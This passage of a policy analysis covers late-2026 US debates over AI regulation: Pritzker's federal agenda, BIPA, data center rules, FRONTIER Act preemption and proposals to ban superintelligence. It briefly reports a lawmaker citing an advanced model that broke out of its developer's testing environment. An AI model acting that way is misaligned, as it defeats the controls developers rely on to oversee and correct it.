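BIPA covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans, and scans of the shape of a hand or face. Before collecting any of these, a private company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the data, and must get written consent. The company may not sell the data. It must publish a schedule for destroying the data and may keep it no longer than three years after its last contact with the person.

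Many states have rules about biometric data, but Illinois lets people enforce theirs by suing. A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual damages if those are higher. The Illinois Supreme Court decided in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that people can sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. In that case, an amusement park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a case over software that recognized Illinois users' faces in photographs.

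The law has also affected AI companies outside Illinois. Clearview AI built a facial recognition system from billions of photographs copied from the internet. In 2022, it settled a BIPA lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. A federal law that displaced BIPA could therefore weaken protection in other states too.

Businesses complain that the damages are out of proportion to the harm, and for a while they had a strong case. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violates the law each time it scans someone's finger without consent. A factory where 200 workers each scan a fingerprint four times a day to clock in and out, 250 days a year, would collect 200,000 scans a year. At $1,000 per scan, an employer that was merely negligent could have faced damages of up to $200 million for one year.

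Pritzker signed an amendment in August 2024 that fixed this. Repeated scans of the same person by the same method now count as one violation, so the factory would owe up to $200,000. That is still a significant sum for a small business, but the business would probably survive. The amendment is also evidence that Illinois can correct its own law when the costs become excessive, without Congress having to displace it.

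The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business lobby, wants nearly the opposite of what Pritzker wants. Its priorities for the year include a national privacy law based on Virginia's, "with strong preemption". The Chamber wants the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to enforce the law because it considers private lawsuits "prone to abuse". It specifically wants changes to how people enforce state biometric laws.

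Virginia does require consent before a company uses biometric data to identify a consumer. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and it does not protect people as employees, so the 200 factory workers would have no claim under it. If Congress copied Virginia's law and overrode state laws on the same subject, companies would probably no longer face the lawsuits that make them take BIPA seriously, and BIPA might disappear altogether. The Chamber's best argument is that officials can choose which cases deserve attention, while a plaintiff's lawyer has a reason to bring every case that pays. But an attorney general with a small privacy staff will miss many violations that the people affected would notice.

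The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which a House committee approved by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, would have met Pritzker's condition on this point. It would have overridden many state privacy laws, but one of its exceptions preserved BIPA by name. The full House never voted on it, partly because California's leaders thought it would weaken their state's law. Listing protected laws by name settles most of the uncertainty for the states whose laws are listed, but it doesn't help other states, and each law added to the list makes the national standard less uniform.

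### Data centers and the POWER Act

Pritzker also wants Congress to require data centers to use energy and water efficiently. Data centers house the computers that companies use to train and run AI models and to provide most other online services. The largest use as much electricity as a city, and many use a lot of water for cooling.

An efficiency rule could reduce the electricity each data center uses without limiting the total. Engineers usually judge a data center's energy efficiency by comparing all the electricity it uses with the part that reaches the computers. Suppose the computers need 100 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment need 50 more. A strict rule might force the owner to cut the 50 to 20, which would reduce the total from 150 megawatts to 120. But if the company then built two more identical data centers, all three would meet the rule and together use 360 megawatts.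 Households worried about their electricity bills care about that total and about who pays for the new power lines.

Saving energy can also conflict with saving water. Cooling a building by evaporating water generally takes less electricity than using chillers, but it uses up the water. A sensible national rule would probably have to vary by place, since water is scarce in Arizona and fairly plentiful beside Lake Michigan. This is a reason to let states add their own requirements, as Pritzker wants.

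Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, has proposed a more modest step. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from his office, would require new data centers to report their expected electricity and water use at least 180 days before opening. States would pass the reports to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency for a public annual report, and the federal government could fine owners who gave false information or none. This would give communities advance notice, while Pritzker's proposal would require data centers to meet a standard. The two proposals would work well together because regulators need good figures to set a reasonable standard.

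In Illinois, the debate has been mostly about costs. Lawmakers introduced the POWER Act (Protecting Our Water, Energy and Ratepayers) in February 2026 to make large data centers bring new clean power and pay for the burden they place on the grid, so that other customers would not have to. The bill also covers water use, and it goes much further than an efficiency rule. In September, Pritzker was still asking his AI cabinet to study what to do about the grid and electricity customers, which suggests that Illinois had not yet settled the question.

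Illinois has also encouraged the industry it now wants to control. Since 2019, it has offered tax exemptions to companies that invest at least $250 million in a data center there, if the building is carbon neutral or meets a recognized green building standard. In February, Pritzker proposed suspending new incentives for two years. At the launch of the agenda, Duckworth called for ending federal tax breaks for major technology companies, according to Reed. Congress could end them through budget reconciliation, which would not suit an efficiency rule, but Trump could still veto the bill.

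Pritzker's condition could matter here too, even though Trump left most data center matters out of his plans to override state laws. When Congress sets efficiency standards for household appliances, federal law generally prevents states from setting stricter ones, so that manufacturers can sell the same refrigerator everywhere. If Congress copied that model for data centers, states couldn't set stricter standards for them either. The reason for that limit is weaker for data centers, which aren't shipped from state to state. If the condition protected only existing state laws, Illinois would have to enact something like the POWER Act before Congress acted.

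### The agenda and the 2028 presidential election

Many people read the Day One Agenda as preparation for a presidential campaign. Pritzker released a national program within a day of winning his third term, and gave it to a national broadcaster first. He had also spent millions of dollars on close races in other states, including $1 million for Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor of Texas. NBC News said his support for her had won him goodwill among Hispanic political leaders.

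Pritzker had used similar language earlier in the year. In March, he called on Democrats to prepare a "Project 2029", according to IBTimes UK's *Illinois Democratic Governor Proposes 'Project 2029' to Target Trump Officials*. The name plays on Project 2025, the conservative plan for Trump's second term, and Pritzker's version was about prosecuting Trump officials who had broken the law. In April, he described an "Agenda 48" for the next president, who will be the 48th, and refused to rule out running, The Washington Times reported. In November, a reporter used Pritzker's own phrase when asking whether the new agenda was a Project 2029.

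Pritzker says the agenda is not meant to advance any personal goal. He told reporters that the work had to begin immediately, "not a year from now, not six months from now", and that he was giving Congress a road map for dealing with what voters had said on Tuesday. He has been asked about the presidency for more than a year and always answers that he is focused on Illinois. During a campaign tour in August, he declined to say when he would decide whether to run (Szalinski, 2026, *Pritzker pledges to stay on 'Team Fight'*). In November he gave his usual answer and ended the news conference. Duckworth said she would support him "110%" if he ran.

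The agenda supports both readings. The inclusion of a beef plant in Joslin suggests that it was not written only for a national audience, and the months of work by state agencies suggest that it is more than a list of slogans. But any Democrat would run on a higher minimum wage and abortion rights, and Trump is unlikely to sign much legislation on either. Pritzker could want Congress to pass the agenda and also expect to benefit if it doesn't.

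His ambitions probably affect how he words his requests on AI more than whether he makes them. More than a year before he signed SB 315, he announced his run for a third term and named grappling with artificial intelligence as one of its main tasks (Szalinski and Adams, June 2025, *Pritzker Announces Plans to Seek Third Term as Governor*). His administration will have to enforce the law from January whatever he decides about 2028. But a possible candidate has a reason to keep a federal proposal general. Asking for testing offends almost nobody, but saying which models must pass and who can stop a release would mean choosing between voters who want strict controls and companies that want to build quickly.

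## Responses and prospects, November and December 2026

Pritzker's AI proposal was so general that people mostly debated who should write the rules. In WTTW News's report on his call, Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) objected to the cost of conflicting state laws, while state representative Daniel Didech preferred a strong federal law but defended state action in the meantime. A weak federal law that displaced SB 315 could satisfy Stokes but not Didech.

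If Stokes is right about the cost, that counts against Pritzker's condition, because every state that kept its own law would add to the cost.

### Where state laws conflict and where they match

The number of state rules is growing. Jones (2026) says in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that legislators introduced AI bills in nearly every state whose legislature met in 2026. According to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, they introduced more bills than in 2025 despite Trump's order against state AI laws, and some sponsors were Republicans. CCIA complains that companies now face different definitions, duties and enforcement from one state to the next.

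But two laws strictly conflict only if a company cannot obey both, and few of the differences among the best-known state AI laws meet that test. A company can often follow the strictest state's rule everywhere.

| Subject | How state laws differ | What a national company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports from frontier developers | Illinois and New York generally allow 72 hours, California 15 days | Report within 72 hours everywhere |
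| Outside audits of frontier developers | Illinois requires one every year, while California and New York do not | Have an audit every year |
| Regular reminders that a companion chatbot is not human | New York requires them for all users, California for minors | Remind everyone |
| AI therapy | Illinois bans it, while Utah regulates mental health chatbots without banning them | Offer the service in Utah and block it in Illinois |

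Of these four differences, only the one on therapy forces a company to offer different services in different states. Stokes has a good point about therapy, which is one of the uses she named.

Following the strictest state's rules nationwide also has a political drawback. If Illinois tightens its audit rules, a developer may have to pay more to serve customers in Texas, who had no vote on those rules. This is a fair argument for a national law, though it does not show that the law should bar stricter state rules.

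Enforcement is harder to make uniform. California lets people injured by violations of its companion chatbot law sue the company, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. A company that sells the same chatbot with the same reminders in both states could therefore face different legal risks.

### What the differences cost

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which he expects because companies would adopt AI faster. The remaining $39 billion or so is also a gain for the federal government. The estimate therefore doesn't measure what companies spend to obey several laws, which is what Stokes was talking about. It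 also depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. These figures show how active legislatures were, but they are a poor measure of cost because a narrow law counts as much as a broad one. CCIA said in its December announcement that inconsistent laws can raise compliance costs, but did not say by how much.

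Differences between state laws probably hurt small companies most. If a lawyer charges $20,000 to check a chatbot against one state's law, and ten states have such laws, the full review costs $200,000. That is 10% of annual revenue for a startup that earns $2 million, but 0.04% for a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold.

Stokes's argument is therefore strongest for chatbots, therapy and hiring, where companies of all sizes sell products, and weakest for frontier safety, where the three state laws closely match and most duties fall on companies that can easily afford them. The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, would have limited mainly state frontier safety laws, which would have helped the companies that needed help least.

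The industry also wants more than uniformity. In the spring, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, partly because it would fragment regulation, but he signed it. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, has warned that "an overly restrictive approach" might lead to lawsuits. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the FRONTIER Act. Some CCIA members might prefer several lenient laws to a single strict national one.

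### What Democrats plan to do in January

Two days after Pritzker published his agenda, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers and aides were planning bills to require independent testing of advanced AI systems, clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, and protect consumers from the electricity costs of data centers. The plans cover much of what Pritzker asked for, although he wanted data centers to be efficient and the Democrats in Congress were mainly discussing who would pay for their electricity.

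Chuck Schumer, who will lead the Senate majority, named those electricity costs as a priority. Trahan's deputy chief of staff said Trahan would push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and for a separate law on liability. Zoe Lofgren of California, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to oversee AI. Pritzker's proposal does not name an agency for that role.

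Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value after the election, according to Smith. Claims Journal reported that investors were also worried about whether the industry's enormous spending on AI would pay off, so the loss can't be treated as the market's estimate of what regulation would cost.

### Trahan's change to the FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act never got beyond a discussion draft. Its sponsors moved its frontier safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved 11 other AI bills by mid-September, but that none had reached the House floor.

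On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The July bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas. The update replaces this with "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

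This is very close to what Pritzker asked for two weeks earlier. It is hard to tell whether he influenced it, because state lawmakers and consumer groups had been asking Trahan for much the same thing since June.

The change settles the meaning of "new" but raises the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective". That could be difficult to judge for SB 315, which covers some companies that the July bill leaves out, such as a developer with $600 million in revenue that has spent only $800 million on AI. But the July bill covers help with cyberweapons, which SB 315 does not, and requires a second kind of review at least every six months.

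If a court compared the two laws as a whole, it might decide that the federal law was more protective and set SB 315 aside. The developer with $600 million in revenue would then face no audit requirement. If the court compared them duty by duty, Illinois could keep its audit requirement for that developer, and the federal rules would apply wherever they were stricter. The second method suits Pritzker better, but it would leave companies following parts of two laws. Trahan could prevent years of litigation by specifying in the bill which method courts should use.

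### The division among Democrats

The June draft had shown how far apart Democrats were on preemption. Trahan and two other Democrats were willing to suspend state laws on AI development for three years in return for national rules, but other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. The Washington Examiner reported that industry groups disliked it too.

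Democrats who would accept some preemption have a practical argument. Most states have no law on frontier models, so people there would gain from a national standard even if Illinois lost part of its own law. The party also needs Republican votes in the Senate, and preemption is the main thing Republicans want from a bill.

Democrats who refuse preemption worry about enforcement of the federal rules, which would mostly fall to Trump's appointees until January 2029. If a state gave up its law and the Commerce Department then did little, people in that state would be worse off.

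The election made it easier to refuse concessions. While Republicans decided which bills came to a vote in the House, Trahan had to offer them something to get a hearing. From January, Democrats can bring a bill to the House floor and pass it alone. They will still need Republican support in the Senate, so they may have to make concessions there instead.

Trahan has now moved most of the way toward the Democrats who refused, and she could lose Republican support as a result. In their summary of the July bill, the sponsors promised uniform standards that would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A federal floor cannot make standards uniform, because any state could still set stricter rules. Obernolte has worked for preemption since 2025 and would have to give up much of what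 he wanted.

Some Republicans have reasons beyond preemption to support the bill. Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of its sponsors, argued for it by citing an advanced model that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. "Innovation and guardrails are not opposites," she said in a statement published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Some Democrats want Congress to go much further than audits. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

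A developer may not know that a model will be superintelligent until after training it, so a ban on finished systems alone could come too late. The precursor rule addresses this problem, but the earlier in development a law applies, the more ordinary systems it covers. The libertarian magazine Reason made this objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

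Casar has since proposed a narrower measure. Reason reported in November that he called a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The concern is that a self-improving system could become dangerous within days or weeks. A yearly audit would be far too slow to catch this, and an incident report would come only after something had gone wrong.

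Casar's ban would be easier to defend than a ban on all superintelligence. But developers already use AI to write code and run experiments for their next models, so to make the ban workable, Congress would have to specify how much of that work people must direct. Inspectors would also need to see what happens inside the companies. SB 315 gives Illinois a little of this information through summaries of risk from internal use, but those summaries were not designed to detect self-improvement.

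Sanders was still campaigning for the full ban in early December, when he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, Newsweek reported. Pritzker opposes that ban. His request for monitoring could support a law like Casar's, but WTTW News does not report that his agenda includes a position on self-improving AI.

### Other bills on model safety

Members of the outgoing Congress also introduced narrower bills that could be reintroduced in January. The table lists four from Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

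| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Richard Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) | Hold developers and deployers liable for harm from their AI systems, with a right to sue under federal law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Jay Obernolte and Chuck Grassley (Republicans) | Protect employees who report AI security weaknesses or violations |
| RISE Act | Cynthia Lummis (Republican) | Give some AI developers immunity from civil lawsuits if they meet certain conditions |
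| GUARD Act | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Require AI chatbots to verify users' ages and make certain disclosures |

The AI LEAD Act resembles Trahan's plans on liability. It will need a new Democratic sponsor in the Senate because Durbin is retiring.

The RISE Act takes the opposite approach, but the two bills could be combined in a bargain that gives companies some protection from lawsuits if they pass strict audits. Developers might prefer this to preemption of state safety laws they already follow. It would be controversial, because someone harmed by an audited model might have no one to sue.

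The whistleblower bill is probably the easiest of the four to pass. It places little burden on companies unless they retaliate against their staff, and Republicans lead it in both chambers. It would also help enforce every other rule, since officials often learn about violations from employees. But it would be only a small part of what Pritzker asked for.

### Public opinion and campaign money

In an October poll, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said it was developing too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a Reuters poll published the same month, most voters wanted new government regulations on AI and thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking its risks seriously enough.

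These results help supporters of a federal law, but they do not settle what it should contain. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast could support yearly audits, Casar's ban, or something no member of Congress has proposed. The polls also do not measure how much people care about the issue. AI was rarely a leading issue in the campaign, so a senator who blocked an AI bill in 2027 might not lose many votes over it.

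The AI industry funded opposing groups to influence the election. Leading the Future, a political committee that favors a single national framework, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger AI safeguards and whose leaders include Brad Carson, who criticized the June draft.

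It is hard to tell how much either side's spending on AI affected the results. Democrats won by such wide margins, and on so many other issues, that it probably decided few races. The money may matter more from now on, because new members know that well-funded groups will be watching how they vote.

### What Trump might sign

Claims Journal reported that Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. WTTW News, covering Pritzker's call, was uncertain whether Trump would have any interest in signing a bill. *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, an NPR story by McQue (2026), predicted stiff opposition from the Trump administration. On 6 November, three days after the election, Trump offered to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, but gave no details.

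In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would replace many state laws. The president would therefore probably sign a bill with light requirements and strong preemption of state law, but Democrats have no reason to send him one.

Trump has also signed a binding law that affects AI companies. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The bill had sponsors from both parties and dealt with a harm that almost nobody defends. His signing it suggests he might accept another narrow rule on a popular subject, such as children's safety. It is weaker evidence that he would accept rules for frontier developers, who are central to his plans for competing with China.

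The White House has opposed a frontier AI bill even from a Republican. In early 2026, it sent a letter calling a bill by Utah state legislator Doug Fiefia "unfixable", and the bill then died in the Utah Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Officials may have objected mainly to a state making the rules, in which case they could be more open to similar rules from Congress. The letter does not seem to have hurt Fiefia with voters, since he later unseated a state senator.

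### A compromise bill

For the FRONTIER Act to become law, Trahan or another member would have to reintroduce it after 3 January, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. It would then need at least four Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump would have to sign it or let it become law without his signature.

The sponsors would need something to offer Republicans in place of a ceiling on state rules. They could copy Section 17 of SB 315 into federal law. A developer that followed the federal rules would then satisfy any substantially equivalent state rule. States could still set stricter rules, but a developer would not have to file nearly the same report in four places. This would address the complaint about duplication and still meet Pritzker's condition.

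Another possibility is to protect the three existing state laws and block new ones for a few years. Pritzker's reported wording would allow him to accept this. Legislators in states without such laws would probably object, and Illinois might too if it wanted to strengthen its audits.

Trump would be the hardest person to persuade. Democrats could present the bill as a way to put his White House Accord into law, since the six companies that signed it have already agreed to outside audits. This could work if he wanted credit for it, but he would probably ask for preemption in return. A law with a real floor is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless events change his mind or lead enough Republicans to override a veto.

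Events have changed minds before. Trahan agreed to work with Obernolte after Anthropic announced Mythos, and Houchin used a model's escape to make her case. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. He thought the chance of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". Mills may be right, but a law written hurriedly after a disaster might not be good, and frightened members might pay little attention to its effect on state laws.

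### A provision in a must-pass bill

Mills also suggested that Democrats could put AI rules into a bill that Congress has to pass every year, such as the one that sets military policy. Trump would have to veto the whole bill to block the rules. Democrats would still need 60 votes in the Senate, but Republicans who disliked the AI provision might accept it to pass the rest of the bill.

Trump has vetoed the annual defense bill before, in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress overrode the veto, but he was about to leave office, and Republicans may be more reluctant to defy him in 2027. Using the defense bill could also take most of a year, since it usually passes in December.

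Supporters of preemption can use the same method. Republicans control both chambers until 3 January, and this year's defense bill is an obvious one to attach preemption to. But they hold 53 Senate seats and would need seven Democrats to end debate. Few Democrats would give up state laws in December when their party will control Congress in January. Republican leaders dropped the same idea a year ago in better circumstances, so preemption looks unlikely to pass before the new Congress begins.

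Congress could also use a spending bill to bar the Justice Department from spending money on lawsuits against state AI laws. That would meet the part of Pritzker's request about leaving state laws alone, though it would create no duties for developers. It would also be much easier to write than a frontier safety law.

### Hearings and subpoenas

Democrats don't need Trump's agreement to investigate. From January, their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas for testimony and documents. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats sent a letter asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools did things their designers had not intended. The companies could ignore that letter, but the same members will be able to demand answers by subpoena.

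The White House Accord would be a natural place to start. The companies are supposed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but they have not promised to publish what the auditors find. A committee could subpoena the findings and release whatever was safe to make public. Congress would then have better evidence about whether AI audits work before deciding whether to require them.

AI safety will have to compete with other investigations. Many of the most recent plans collected in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) concern the chipmaker Nvidia, including its compliance with export controls and the reinstatement of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Several Republicans have also demanded answers about the government's part in his reinstatement, which suggests that some of them are willing to question the administration about an AI company,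 though we cannot infer from a dispute over chip exports how they would vote on model testing.

Investigations also have limits. If a company refused a subpoena, Congress could hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and a civil lawsuit could take years. Most large companies would probably cooperate to avoid bad publicity. Even then, a committee could find out what a developer did and embarrass it, but could not fine it or order it to test its next model. For the time being, SB 315 and the laws in California and New York would remain the main binding rules on frontier safety.
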